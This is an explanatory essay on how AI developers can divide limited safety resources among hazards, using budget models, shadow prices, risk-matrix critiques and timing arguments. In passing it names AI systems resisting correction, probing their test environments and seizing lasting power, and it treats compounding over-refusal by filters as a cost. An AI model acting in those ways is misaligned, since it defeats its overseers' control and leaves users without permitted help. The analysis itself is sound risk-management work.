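# Choosing which AI risks to address when safety resources are limited

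## The choice a developer faces

Developers of advanced AI systems have to divide a limited amount of safety work among several hazards. A developer here is an organisation that trains or releases AI systems and decides how to spend its own safety resources. A hazard is a distinct way in which a system could cause serious harm, and a safety measure is anything the developer does to lower one or more hazards, such as an evaluation, a filter, a security control or a delay. Decision analysts, economists, moral philosophers and lawyers have all worked on versions of the problem of choosing among hazards, mostly without AI in mind.

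A developer might have thirty safety specialists and ten weeks until a release. Its new model might help someone make a pathogen (biological misuse), break into computer systems (cyberattack) or mislead millions of people at once (mass manipulation). The model might also act against its operators' instructions and resist correction (loss of control). The developer judges the four hazards about equally serious. Thorough work on each would take 120 specialist-weeks, or 480 in total, but the team has only 300. The developer can deal fully with two hazards and do half the work on a third, give each hazard a little over 60 per cent of the work it needs, or postpone the release.

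The figures in this example are invented, but such shortages are common. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) starts its advice on priorities from the premise that governance resources and public attention are limited, which forces trade-offs between risks. Real cases also differ from this example in ways that can make the shortage easier or harder to manage. Many risk-management methods work against several types of risk at once, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out. For instance, a monitor that catches a model probing its test environment for weaknesses helps address both cyberattack and loss of control, so the four hazards need not each require separate safeguards. However, specialists can't always do each other's work. A virologist can't secure a server, so the developer could not divide the 300 specialist-weeks freely among the hazards.

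### What runs short

A developer can run out of at least six things: money, specialists' time, computing power (compute), calendar time, users' tolerance of refusals, and senior leaders' attention. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a similar list. It requires providers to give their risk managers people, money, compute and access to information, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. A developer's safety budget is how much money, staff time, compute, calendar time and usefulness it will give up for safety.

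Events at two large developers in 2026 suggest that these resources do not convert easily into one another, which makes it hard for a developer to add them up in dollars. In August, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, found preliminary evidence that its upcoming model Astra might have critical cyberattack capabilities, and it moved Astra into more secure computing environments. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* gives OpenAI's own figures for the following week, when the processors allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent and a rise in allocation to other models offset about 85 per cent of the drop. Compute evidently moves easily between models. But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that a significant number of Astra workloads remained on hold until the company had fully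 migrated them to the new environments. Engineers had to do that work, and more processors would presumably not have shortened the wait. The safeguards also used compute, and OpenAI put the overhead of its monitoring at roughly 20 per cent of the inference compute (the compute used to run a model) being monitored.

Staff time is somewhat easier to redirect, though other work is delayed. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company, which develops the Claude models, moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in the spring, and its product teams paused most new features. Expert judgement was scarcer. Anthropic was producing training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises, faster than it could vet them, and a person had to rule on every environment that its automated checks flagged. Partly for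 this reason, it froze all changes to those environments for about a month, during which it flagged problems in over 10 per cent of them. In effect, it made up for limited review capacity by taking more time. Extra reviewers alone might not have been enough, because some reviewers had dismissed valid warnings as false alarms.

Calendar time is scarce when a company treats its release date as fixed. The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* describes two OpenAI employees who warned executives about weak monitoring during model tests. The executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible for the models to come out on time. A spokesperson told the newspaper that OpenAI takes security concerns seriously and had slowed some development. David Robinson, who oversaw safety reports for 12 of the company's launches before he resigned,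 similarly complains in Reuters' *‘Time for trial and error is over’* that the company "sprints from one launch to the next". OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to. These accounts come from dissatisfied insiders at one firm and deserve some caution, but they describe a shortage of time rather than money. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic made a milder admission after Claude criticised the company's published account of its models' risks. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said that, with more time, it would have been worthwhile to address two of them in more detail.

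Users have limited patience for refusals. Anthropic's generally available models run with classifiers, programs that check inputs and outputs in real time and block requests such as those for malware. The company reduces these safeguards for cyber evaluators and some early partners, because full blocking would interfere with capability tests and defensive security work. If a developer also adds a biology filter and a persuasion filter, each will block some more legitimate requests, and the same customers may run into all three. Money helps only indirectly, by paying specialists to build more accurate filters.

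Leaders' attention is the easiest of the six to overlook. Under the AI risk framework of NIST, the US standards institute, executive leaders take responsibility for decisions about AI risks, and a company has a limited number of them. OpenAI employees told The New York Times that the company's president and its chief information security officer made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and that the chief executive was not closely involved. Many of the goals in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* need large company-wide efforts, so someone senior has to coordinate departments that would otherwise be doing other work. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* concludes that how much usefulness a measure sacrifices is one important predictor of its political feasibility inside the company, but might not account for most of it. A measure that sacrifices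 little usefulness can still fail if no leader sponsors it.

### Two senses of "comparable"

The developer in the opening case called its four hazards about equally serious. This could mean that the expected harm of each is roughly the same, or that the developer lacks good enough evidence to rank them. The hazards count as comparable either way, but the two situations call for different responses.

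Expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Suppose that biological misuse has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a million people, and a cyberattack on hospitals and power grids has a 1 in 10 chance of killing 10,000:

- biological misuse: 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 expected deaths
- cyberattack: 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,000 expected deaths

The two risks are equal by this measure, although one is a remote chance of an enormous loss and the other is a substantial chance of a much smaller loss.

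Safety-critical industries set numerical limits on risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites the American aviation rule that the probability of failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. AI developers have few comparable figures and mostly rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger extra safeguards. Crossing a threshold indicates that a harm has become possible but not how probable it is, so developers can't use thresholds to compare expected harm across hazards.

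Ziosi and colleagues observe that there are no relevant historical data on loss of control. An estimate might therefore put the chance that it causes a disaster killing a million people anywhere between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100, which makes the expected harm anything from 10 to 10,000 deaths. If the estimate for cyberattack is 500 to 2,000 deaths, that range falls entirely within the first, and nobody can say which hazard is worse. Comparing the midpoints would produce a ranking that the estimates do not support. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can compress uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, particularly when people use them to compare domains or allocate resources.

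Better data would not remove some of the difficulty. Deaths from a pathogen, economic losses from cybercrime and the slow erosion of public trust have no agreed common scale, and Ziosi and colleagues acknowledge that such harms "may seem incommensurable". Even people within a single company can disagree about the risks of its own systems. According to Claude's review, as reported by The Next Web, the decision to raise the risk level in Anthropic's assessment was "genuinely contested" internally, with senior people on both sides.

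If two hazards really are equal in expected harm, studying their size further will not help to choose between them, so the developer may as well choose by what its measures would achieve and the resources they need. If the hazards are merely hard to rank, a few weeks of testing might show that one is far worse, and that testing could be the best use of the next specialist-week. Timing matters in both cases. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* sorts risks by urgency as well as potential consequences, and treats a risk's position as changing when capabilities spread or safeguards improve. Hazards that are comparable now may therefore not be comparable in six months.

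### Cumulative and materially limiting costs

A cumulative cost is the total of many costs that would each be affordable alone. New parents may find it easy to justify spending $50 or so on a stair gate, a smoke alarm, cupboard locks or a better car seat, but twenty such purchases add up to about $1,000.

A cost is materially limiting when paying it means giving up something of comparable importance. The $1,000 is materially limiting if it was meant for replacing the car's worn brakes, but a family with ample savings could spend it without giving up anything that matters. A single large cost, such as a repair bill, can also be materially limiting.

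These are working definitions and not terms of art, and the phrase "comparable importance" leaves room for a judgement of value. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. This establishes that the cost was large. Whether it was materially limiting depends on what the delayed research would have done, and for whom. If the delay held up a product launch, the company lost revenue; if it held up work on keeping models under control, one safety measure had displaced another. OpenAI seems to have had the latter possibility in view, since it moved safety and alignment workloads to the new environments first. (Alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as intended.)

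### Three questions

People who discuss limited safety resources often fail to separate three questions: which hazards to address, how much to spend on safety overall, and whether to continue an activity when the developer cannot address all its hazards. A developer can answer one of these well and another badly. The developer in the opening case might divide its 300 specialist-weeks perfectly when it should have hired more people, or hire enough people and still be wrong to release the model.

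NIST's framework separates two of these questions, in text reproduced in Mondaq's *Implementing the NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*. One provision calls for organisations to determine whether the development or deployment of a system should proceed, and another calls for them to prioritise the treatment of risks by impact, likelihood and "available resources or methods". The second provision takes the resources as given, so it doesn't help organisations decide how large they should be.

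A developer, though, partly chooses its own resources. Thirty specialists who have sixteen weeks instead of ten supply 480 specialist-weeks, enough for all four hazards. The shortage in the opening case therefore comes partly from the release date, which the developer set. A developer can also stop some work without stopping all of it. Ziosi and colleagues list delay, restriction and additional mitigation as alternatives to deployment. In August 2026 OpenAI combined several of these when it paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, kept its largest planned run on hold and let smaller-scale work continue. When Astra's processors were reallocated, most of that compute went to other models, so a decision to stop should specify which activity it covers.

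There is no settled way to combine judgements about single hazards into a judgement about the whole system. Developers' safety frameworks tend to cover similar hazards and usually decide whether each risk is acceptable separately. Ziosi and colleagues find that the criteria for accepting the total risk are often absent or implicit, and they leave open whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. If it should, a developer that has dealt with only two of four hazards still could not release the model, even if it had picked the right two to address.

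No single kind of evidence covers the whole choice. Formal models are most useful for allocation. Given probabilities, costs and the effect of each measure, an analyst can calculate which mix lowers expected harm the most. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) breaks cyberattacks into steps so that defenders can find the bottlenecks and put scarce resources there. This could guide a choice among cyber defences, but comparing cyber defence with protection from mass manipulation requires a common scale from outside the model. An analyst can also use economic models to calculate a total budget once someone has specified how much a society would give up to remove a risk. Ziosi and colleagues caution that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to safety-critical decisions under high uncertainty and to harms that nobody can quantify.

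Moral argument addresses questions whose answers the models assume, such as whether the larger number of people always has the stronger claim and how much anyone must sacrifice for strangers. It also addresses whether a developer should continue at all. Unlike a passer-by who cannot rescue everyone from a fire they did not start, a developer that cannot control every hazard of its AI model could decline to release it. Legal requirements apply however a developer ranks its hazards, and they can prohibit an activity outright. But they differ between jurisdictions, and a lawful act may still be wrong.

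Experiments and surveys, including expert ratings of AI risks, show how people rank harms and what they would trade for safety. These are judgements, and a popular ranking can be mistaken. Field studies record which limits developers run into. In the interviews behind *The Perils of Agency* (2026), for instance, 9 of 35 people who build products on AI agents cited time pressure as a reason for putting off work on risks. This is good evidence that time runs short in practice, but it doesn't show that the nine were right to wait.

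## Decision analysis: ranking measures by what they achieve

Decision analysts, who study choices under uncertainty and limited means, compare measures by how much harm each one removes for what it costs, because the size of a hazard does not show how much anyone can do about it. A developer that starts with its worst hazard and works down the list until the budget runs out can waste much of the money. The worst hazard may be one that no affordable measure lowers by more than a few per cent, while a cheap filter would halve the fourth-worst.

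### The budget problem

Suppose that a developer has n possible measures. Measure j costs cⱼ and lowers total expected harm by rⱼ. Let xⱼ be 1 if the developer adopts the measure and 0 if it does not, and let L be the safety budget, counted in a single unit such as specialist-weeks. The developer has to choose the x's so as to

- maximise r₁x₁ + r₂x₂ + … + rₙxₙ (the harm removed)
- while keeping c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ ≤ L (the total cost within the budget)

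Choosing the measures that remove the most harm with limited resources is an example of what mathematicians call the knapsack problem, named after a hiker who must decide what to pack under a weight limit. The size of a hazard matters only because it limits how much harm a measure can remove.

Take four hazards with an expected harm of 100 each, a budget of 10, and one measure for each hazard:

| Measure | Cost | Harm removed | Harm removed per unit of cost |
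|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 60 | 6 |
| B | 5 | 40 | 8 |
| C | 4 | 30 | 7.5 |
| D | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The hazards are the same size, so ranking them by size does not help a developer choose. If the developer picked the most effective measure, A, it would spend its whole budget of 10 and remove 60. B, C and D together also cost 10, but they remove 75. The developer reaches this better package by ranking the measures by the last column. It buys B, then C, can no longer afford A, and spends its last unit on D.

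The ratio is a good but imperfect guide. If A removed 76 instead of 60, its ratio would be 7.6, still below B's, so the developer would again buy B, C and D and remove 75, one less than A alone would. The loss can be much larger. With a budget of 10, a measure that costs 1 and removes 9 has a better ratio than one that costs 10 and removes 80, but buying the first leaves too little for the second. To limit such losses, the developer can compare the package chosen by ratio with the single most effective affordable measure and take the better of the two, which always achieves at least half of the best possible total. With a few dozen measures, a computer can usually find the best package exactly.

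Much safety work is divisible, so a developer can fund twelve weeks of testing or thirteen. If a thirteenth week on biological misuse would prevent 8 units of harm and the last week on cyberattack prevents 3, moving that week from cyberattack to biological misuse prevents about 5 more. The developer should keep moving weeks until the last week spent on each hazard prevents the same amount of harm. Economists call this equalising marginal returns. The amount at which the hazards level out is the budget's shadow price, which is the risk reduction the developer would lose if the budget were one week smaller. A hazard gets no funding if its first week would prevent less harm than this.

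Suppose two hazards are equally serious, and s units of spending remove 20√s from the first and 10√s from the second. The marginal returns are 10/√s and 5/√s, which are equal when the first hazard gets four times as much as the second. Under the rule, a budget of 10 therefore splits into 8 and 2 and removes about 70.7. An even split removes 67.1, and spending everything on the more tractable hazard removes 63.2. The rule depends on diminishing returns. Some measures, such as locking every door in a building, do almost nothing until they are complete, and the developer should treat those as all-or-nothing purchases.

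### Measures that lower several hazards

Suppose the example in which A removes 76 also includes a fifth measure, E, which protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Thieves could strip out the safeguards and misuse the model in many ways, so we assume that E removes 15 from each of the four hazards, at a cost of 6. Its total is 60, or 10 per unit of cost, the best ratio of any measure. E and C together use the whole budget and remove 90, if their effects add.

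A developer that gave each hazard to a separate team might miss this package. Each team would see a measure that costs 6 and removes 15 from its own hazard, a ratio of 2.5, and would reject it. The developer should therefore list measures rather than hazards, and count each measure's effect on every hazard.

Whether the effects add is an empirical question, and it can change the answer. C removes 30 of the 100 units in its own hazard. If E removes 15 per cent of whatever harm is left in each hazard, it takes only 10.5 from that one, and the package removes 85.5. If C already stops everything that E would have stopped there, the package removes only 75, one less than A alone. Measures can also strengthen each other. A filter on a model's answers is of little use once someone has stolen the weights and removed the filter, so C may not achieve its full 30 without E. An analyst has to estimate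 r for whole packages in such cases. (Hazards themselves can also interact, a separate complication that economists have modelled.)

### Risk matrices and simple scores

Many organisations set priorities with a risk matrix, a table that combines ratings for frequency and severity into a priority such as low, medium or high. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2008) analysed these tables mathematically and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10 per cent. Very different risks can share a rating, and two users can give the same risk opposite ratings.

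Cox also showed that a matrix can do worse than chance. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain his example, a table with two levels of frequency and two of severity. Hazards that are high on both scales count as high risk, hazards that are low on both count as low, and the mixed cells count as medium. Suppose that frequency falls as severity rises, so that frequency = z − severity. Let both scales run from 0 to 1, with the boundary between low and high at 0.5 and z at 0.75:

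- frequency 0.35 × severity 0.40 = risk of 0.14, in the low cell
- frequency 0.10 × severity 0.65 = risk of 0.065, in the medium cell

The hazard with less than half the risk gets the higher priority. With these numbers, every hazard rated medium carries less risk than every hazard rated low, so anyone who follows the matrix gets all such comparisons wrong, while choosing at random would get half of them right. Ranking errors are more likely when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, but they can also happen when the two are unrelated, as Eight to Late (2009), a blog that works through the proof, points out.

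That correlation is probably common. Vatanpour and colleagues expect it in many settings where people use matrices, because risk managers have already made the most serious events rarer. It also fits the earlier example in which biological misuse was much less likely than a cyberattack but would kill far more people.

To test how much this matters in practice, Vatanpour and colleagues built a matrix for twelve infections that people can catch from blood transfusions, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. Frequency and severity had a correlation of −0.81, strong enough to cause ranking errors. The matrix nevertheless put the real infections in roughly the right order, although its low category covered a thousandfold range of risk. Reversals appeared only after the team added four data points generated from a curve fitted to the real ones. Two of these landed in the medium category with risks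 of 0.21 and 0.5, while a real infection with an estimated risk of 10 was in the low category. The researchers concluded that matrices should inform decisions but not drive them. The results are only modestly reassuring, because they come from one dataset with hardly any medium risks and no high ones.

Practitioners defend matrices mainly for their speed and clarity. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, values them because they produce timely results in workshops and present complex data concisely, though he grants that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings. In a reply to Cox, Talbot objects that the only table of consequences in Cox's paper defines them poorly and that the paper lacks proper descriptions of likelihood. Better definitions would help two users agree on a rating, but they would not fix the problem in the example above, where the matrix reverses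 the order even though the numbers are exact.

A better defence of simple scores is that linear scoring models can outperform intuition if someone checks their predictions against what happens, according to Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009). *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) aims to make such checks possible for public hazard warnings by basing the matrix on probabilistic forecasts and evaluating the warnings consistently. An AI developer could check a score this way for false alarms or minor break-ins, but not for engineered pandemics, because there are no past cases to compare with the score.

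Even an accurate matrix would leave out the cost of reducing each risk. Cox (2012), in *Evaluating and Improving Risk Formulas for Allocating Limited Budgets to Expensive Risk‐Reduction Opportunities*, used simulations to compare simple formulas that ignore this cost, such as probability × impact, with the best possible allocation of the same budget. In some cases the simple formulas achieved as little as 60 per cent of the best allocation's risk reduction. An index of risk reduction per unit of cost achieved 98 to 100 per cent, except at the smallest budgets, which fund very few measures.

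Cox chose conditions that favoured the simple formulas, with components that were statistically independent and evenly spread, so their poor results are good evidence against them. But he also assumed that the opportunities to reduce risk did not interact. AI safety measures often do interact, so a developer should not expect 98 per cent from a ratio that ignores overlap. The developer also has to estimate how much each measure reduces risk, which is harder than rating a hazard "high".

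### Which hazards can wait

The budget problem above covers a single period, but a developer can also leave a hazard until next year. Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, studied this choice for existential risks, which threaten human extinction or a comparable permanent loss. He concluded that, all else being equal, people should prioritize risks that might come early. Only people working now can prepare for a risk that arrives soon, so there is less time to work on it and each extra unit of work is likely to achieve more.

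His first model compares safety work for the case where roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years with work for the case where it arrives 20 to 70 years from now. The value of the early work relative to the later work is the product of three ratios:

(probability of early arrival ÷ probability of late arrival) × (relevance of today's work to the early problem ÷ its relevance to the late one) × (total resources the late problem will receive ÷ total resources the early one will receive)

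The resources enter this way because nobody knows how hard either problem is, even to within a factor of ten or a hundred. Cotton-Barratt argues that under such uncertainty, the chance of success rises roughly with the logarithm of the resources. Going from 10 researchers to 20 then adds as much to the chance of success as going from 100 to 200, so one extra researcher is worth ten times as much on the smaller project. The median estimates from his colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, gave 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or about 3.3. Extra work on early arrival therefore appeared about three times as valuable, even though early arrival seemed much less likely.

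A second model assumes that work done today attracts more work later, so a 1 per cent increase in the field persists as the field grows. The comparison then depends on how much work people have already done on each problem. The medians, 0.22 and 3, multiply to 0.66, which makes work on the later problem about 1.5 times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt designed the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them.

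The numbers are weak evidence. They are more than a decade old, and each median comes from five to eight guesses. Combining the lowest guesses in the first model gives about 0.12, while combining the highest gives about 150. The structure of the argument is more useful, but it needs adjusting for a single developer. Cotton-Barratt counts everyone's future work on a problem. Outsiders may never work on a flaw in one company's own monitoring, so the developer can't postpone the work on the assumption that they will help.

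The same hazard may also need different work at different times. *Timing of existential risk mitigation*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of climate change. If climate change has large effects within the next decade, the likely cause is unforeseen feedbacks rather than slow warming from industrial emissions. A developer that postpones all work on cyberattacks might therefore postpone monitoring it needs for this release along with research that could wait for the next one.

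The debate over AI welfare, the question of how to treat AI systems if they can suffer or have interests of their own, involves a similar division. People who would postpone this work argue that it depends on hard problems in the philosophy of mind, that far fewer digital minds will exist soon than may exist later, and that advanced AI could do the research much faster. They also argue that preventing AI systems from taking control doesn't require this work, so it can wait until that danger has passed.

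Those who want to start now reply that the chance to use better research might never come. A small group, or an AI system, might gain lasting power and lock in its values before anyone has done that research. Or nobody might gain that much control, and many groups could keep creating digital minds according to the views they already hold. Moral attitudes tend to change slowly, and protections could become more expensive as AI systems become more profitable.

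Both sides are partly right, because they are partly talking about different tasks. Suppose a unit of work would achieve m₁ now or m₂ later, with a probability q that later will be too late. Waiting is better if (1 − q) × m₂ is larger than m₁. If advanced AI would make philosophical research ten times as productive, waiting is better if q is below 90 per cent. For work on norms and company policies, m₂ may be no larger than m₁ because attitudes may harden, and then almost any risk of being too late favours starting now. This supports doing the policy work early and leaving most of the difficult philosophy until later, but it does not settle whether welfare work should displace work on other hazards. Moving scarce safety specialists to welfare work could set back work on those hazards, even if the welfare work needs little money.

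### Paying for information before committing

Cotton-Barratt's colleagues made such different guesses that replacing one person's estimates with another's could reverse the conclusion. Few people had studied the quantities involved, so he also thought better estimates might be easy to get and worth having. A developer with poorly understood hazards is in a similar position, and can spend part of its budget on finding out what its measures would achieve.

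Suppose a developer has a budget of 10 and can afford one of two programmes, each costing 9. The cyber programme is certain to remove 50 units of harm. The loss-of-control programme is equally likely to remove 90 or 10, so its expected value is also 50. The developer can spend the remaining 1 on a small measure that removes 5 more units of harm, for a total of 55, or on a test that reveals how well the loss-of-control programme would work. If the result is good, the developer chooses that programme and removes 90, and if it is bad, the developer chooses the cyber programme and removes 50. The test therefore raises the expected total to 70, which makes it worth much more than the small measure.

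Real tests are sometimes wrong. If this one is right 75 per cent of the time, the average falls to 60, still above 55. At 60 per cent accuracy it falls to 54, and the developer should skip the test. The break-even accuracy is 62.5 per cent. Even a perfectly accurate test is worthless if no result would change the decision. For example, if the loss-of-control programme could remove at most 45, the developer would choose the cyber programme whatever the test showed. Before commissioning an evaluation, a developer should therefore write down which results would change its plans. It should also count the calendar time, because a three-week test takes almost a third of a ten-week schedule.

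### Harms without a common unit

All these calculations add up harm in one unit. When harms differ in kind, a developer can give each kind a weight and sum the weighted scores. Multi-attribute utility theory does this with axioms that keep the choices consistent, which give it more solid foundations than ordinary scoring, according to Eight to Late. But someone still has to supply the weights, and people may reasonably refuse to say how many stolen bank accounts equal one death.

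Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a different treatment for companies that run language models. RADE stands for risk-adjusted deployment efficiency. They separate failures with a defensible price, such as wasted staff time, from failures that people can only rank by severity, such as a dangerous clinical error. The operator then maximises

utility − λ × (running costs + retries + human review + expected cost of priced failures)

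where λ converts costs into units of utility. Severe failures do not appear in this formula. Each kind k has its own limit instead, pₖ ≤ εₖ, where pₖ is the probability of the failure per request and εₖ is the highest probability that the operator may tolerate. The operator first rules out every system that breaks a limit, including limits on delay, privacy and computing resources, and only then compares the rest. In the paper's words, a severe harm is "a budget to respect, not a cost to trade".

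Abbas and colleagues use the difference between benefits and costs because the ratio can be highest for an option that achieves little at very low cost. In their example, one system answers 20 per cent of requests correctly at $0.01 per request, and another answers 90 per cent correctly at $0.10. If each correct answer is worth $1, the cheaper system has the better ratio, 20 against 9, but the other produces more net value per request, $0.80 against $0.19. This is not a reason to avoid using ratios to order purchases within a fixed safety budget, since the aim there is still the largest total.

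It matters who sets the limits, because an operator that sets its own has an interest in making them loose. Abbas and colleagues therefore want regulators, independent overseers or the people at risk to help set them, and want the limits and their justification published. Harms to people who did not accept the risk should count as severe failures by default. The limits should also hold for each affected group separately, because a safe average can hide a much higher failure rate for speakers of one language.

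The proposal is conceptual and has not been tested experimentally. It also uses probabilities per request, which work better for a chatbot that might leak personal data than for a model that might help one person, once, to make a pathogen. A developer can still use the proposal's structure by setting a limit for each severe hazard, then spending the rest of the budget on the measures that remove the most harm per unit of cost.

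Limits still involve trade-offs. In the original example, where A removes 60 units of harm, suppose that buying A is the only way to bring its hazard within the limit. That uses the whole budget, so the developer gives up the 75 units that B, C and D would have removed. The limit therefore leaves 15 more units of harm in total, and people who can't agree on weights may not agree to that either. A limit also gives the developer no reason to reduce a hazard further once it is within the limit. And if two hazards each need the whole budget to come within their limits, no allocation is acceptable, and the developer has to find a larger budget or withhold the model.

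## When small costs add up to a real limit

A developer that can't afford every safety measure may be tempted to conclude that it need not pay for a particular one. Suppose someone at the developer in the opening case proposes work on mass manipulation. A colleague objects that manipulation is no worse than the other three hazards, that it would be arbitrary to single it out, and that the company cannot deal with all four. Put generally, the argument against working on a hazard H runs as follows:

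1. H is no worse than many other hazards.
2. Consistency requires a developer to treat equally bad hazards alike.
3. So if the developer addresses H, it must address all the others.
4. The developer cannot afford to address all of them.
5. Therefore, the developer may ignore H.

### Testing the steps

Step 1 is often plausible, but it concerns only the size of the hazards, not what the available measures would achieve. It is also ambiguous, because "no worse" may mean only that nobody can rank the hazards. In that case, nobody knows whether they are equally bad, and step 2 does not yet apply.

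Step 2 is true if it means that a consistent developer gives a unit of harm the same weight whichever hazard it comes from, but false if it means that the developer must spend equally on each hazard, because measures against one hazard may achieve far more for their cost. A hospital can give one patient a cheap antibiotic and refuse another an unproven treatment costing a million dollars without thinking that the second patient matters less. Step 3 therefore fails, because addressing H commits the developer only to measures against other hazards that achieve at least as much for their cost.

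Step 4 needs evidence, and whether it holds depends largely on what "address" means. The developer in the opening case cannot do thorough work on all four hazards, but it can do some work on each, and more if it postpones the release. Anyone who relies on step 4 should be able to list the measures, their costs and the total.

Critics of the debate about AI and human extinction argue that it draws limited attention and resources away from present harms such as misinformation, privacy violations and biased algorithms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) calls this the Distraction Argument. Part of the argument is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI. Funding for generative AI did rise nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that talk of extinction caused the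 rise, and consider the success of ChatGPT a simpler explanation. They add that even if such talk had caused it, more investment could pay for work on both present and future harms.

Their reply is weaker against a single developer. Public attention and investment can grow, but a team with ten weeks until a release has a fixed number of hours, and an hour spent on one hazard is unavailable for another. The developer still has to show that its resources are fixed in this way.

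Step 5 would not follow even if the first four steps were true. A developer that cannot address all four hazards may still be able to address any one of them. The argument applies equally to biological misuse, cyberattack and loss of control, so a developer that accepted it every time would address nothing and leave its 300 specialist-weeks unused.

A weaker conclusion follows in the special case where the four hazards are equally bad and work on each would take the same resources and achieve the same. The developer may then choose freely among them, so it can leave H out provided that it spends the time on the others.

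### Why "it's cheap" is a poor defence

The argument is stronger as a warning about how developers approve precautions. Someone who wants the company to address H will often say that the measure needs few resources, but the advocates of twenty other measures can say the same. If managers approve each request because it uses only 1 per cent of some resource, they may never look at the total, and precautions that each seemed minor can together bring the company's work close to a halt.

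The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most capable models, says its members typically use several layers of protection because no single measure is reliable enough. They may filter dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, scan its inputs and outputs, restrict who can use it, and share information with outside defenders. The Forum acknowledges that some of these measures make models less useful, and that they vary greatly in the time and resources they need.

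Small losses compound. Suppose that each of twenty measures cuts the speed of development by 1 per cent of whatever speed remains, and that each of twenty filters wrongly refuses 0.5 per cent of harmless requests:

- speed left after twenty measures: 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82, or 82 per cent
- harmless requests refused by at least one filter: 1 − 0.995²⁰ ≈ 0.095, or 9.5 per cent

A project that would have taken a year now takes almost fifteen months, and nearly one harmless request in ten fails, though no single measure seems to have caused either result.

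The second calculation assumes that the filters make their mistakes independently. If all twenty wrongly refused the same requests, the total would stay at 0.5 per cent, and if no two ever refused the same request, it would reach 10 per cent. Delays also depend on how the checks are scheduled. Twenty checks that take three days each will hold up a release for sixty days if one team does them in sequence, but for only three days if twenty teams work at once. A developer therefore can't find the combined effect by adding up the figures that each advocate supplies.

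Economists and moral philosophers study the same pattern. Economists have modelled how many small catastrophes a society should pay to avert, and philosophers ask whether a person must keep making small sacrifices for strangers. In practice, a developer's difficulty is telling a large total that does little damage from a smaller one that crowds out important work.

### Shadow prices

Shadow prices make this distinction exact. A resource's shadow price is the risk reduction lost when there is one unit less of it. The budget problem in decision analysis had one budget and so one shadow price, but a developer with several scarce resources has a shadow price for each. If some of the evaluators' hours go unused, losing one changes nothing, so the shadow price of an hour is zero.

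Let aᵢ be the amount of resource i that a measure uses, and λᵢ the shadow price of that resource. The measure's real cost is then

λ₁a₁ + λ₂a₂ + … + λₘaₘ

where m is the number of resources. The developer should adopt the measure if it reduces risk by more than this sum. An invoice can be a poor guide to the real cost, because a measure may use a great deal of a resource that the developer has to spare.

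Suppose that a developer has idle processors, while its evaluators' 400 hours for the month are all taken. An hour of their time is worth 0.2 units of risk reduction. One proposed measure needs 10,000 processor-hours and 5 evaluator-hours. Another needs hardly any computing and looks cheap, but takes 80 evaluator-hours:

- compute-heavy measure: (0 × 10,000) + (0.2 × 5) = 1 unit displaced
- "cheap" measure: (0 × 10) + (0.2 × 80) = 16 units displaced

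If each measure reduces risk by 6 units, the first leaves the developer 5 units better off and the second leaves it 10 units worse off.

Shadow prices also explain why a measure can displace other work when earlier measures of the same size did not. Suppose that the 400 hours are free at the start of the month and that twenty measures need 25 hours each. The first sixteen use up the free hours without displacing anything. The seventeenth has to take its hours from something else, so the shadow price of an hour rises from zero to the value of whatever the least useful hour was achieving.

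A developer that approves measures as it receives them would now reject the seventeenth, which could be a mistake. The accumulated hours are a reason to drop a measure, but not necessarily the newest one. If the weakest of the first sixteen reduces risk by 5 units (0.2 per hour) and the seventeenth would reduce it by 10, the developer should replace the weakest with the seventeenth and reduce risk by another 5 units.

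These values hold only for small changes, and 80 hours is a fifth of the evaluators' time. The developer would give up its least useful work first and then have to cut more useful work, so the measure might displace more than 16 units. The figure of 0.2 units per hour is also uncertain, but a manager could get a rough estimate by asking the evaluators which task they would drop if they lost ten hours, and what they expected that task to achieve.

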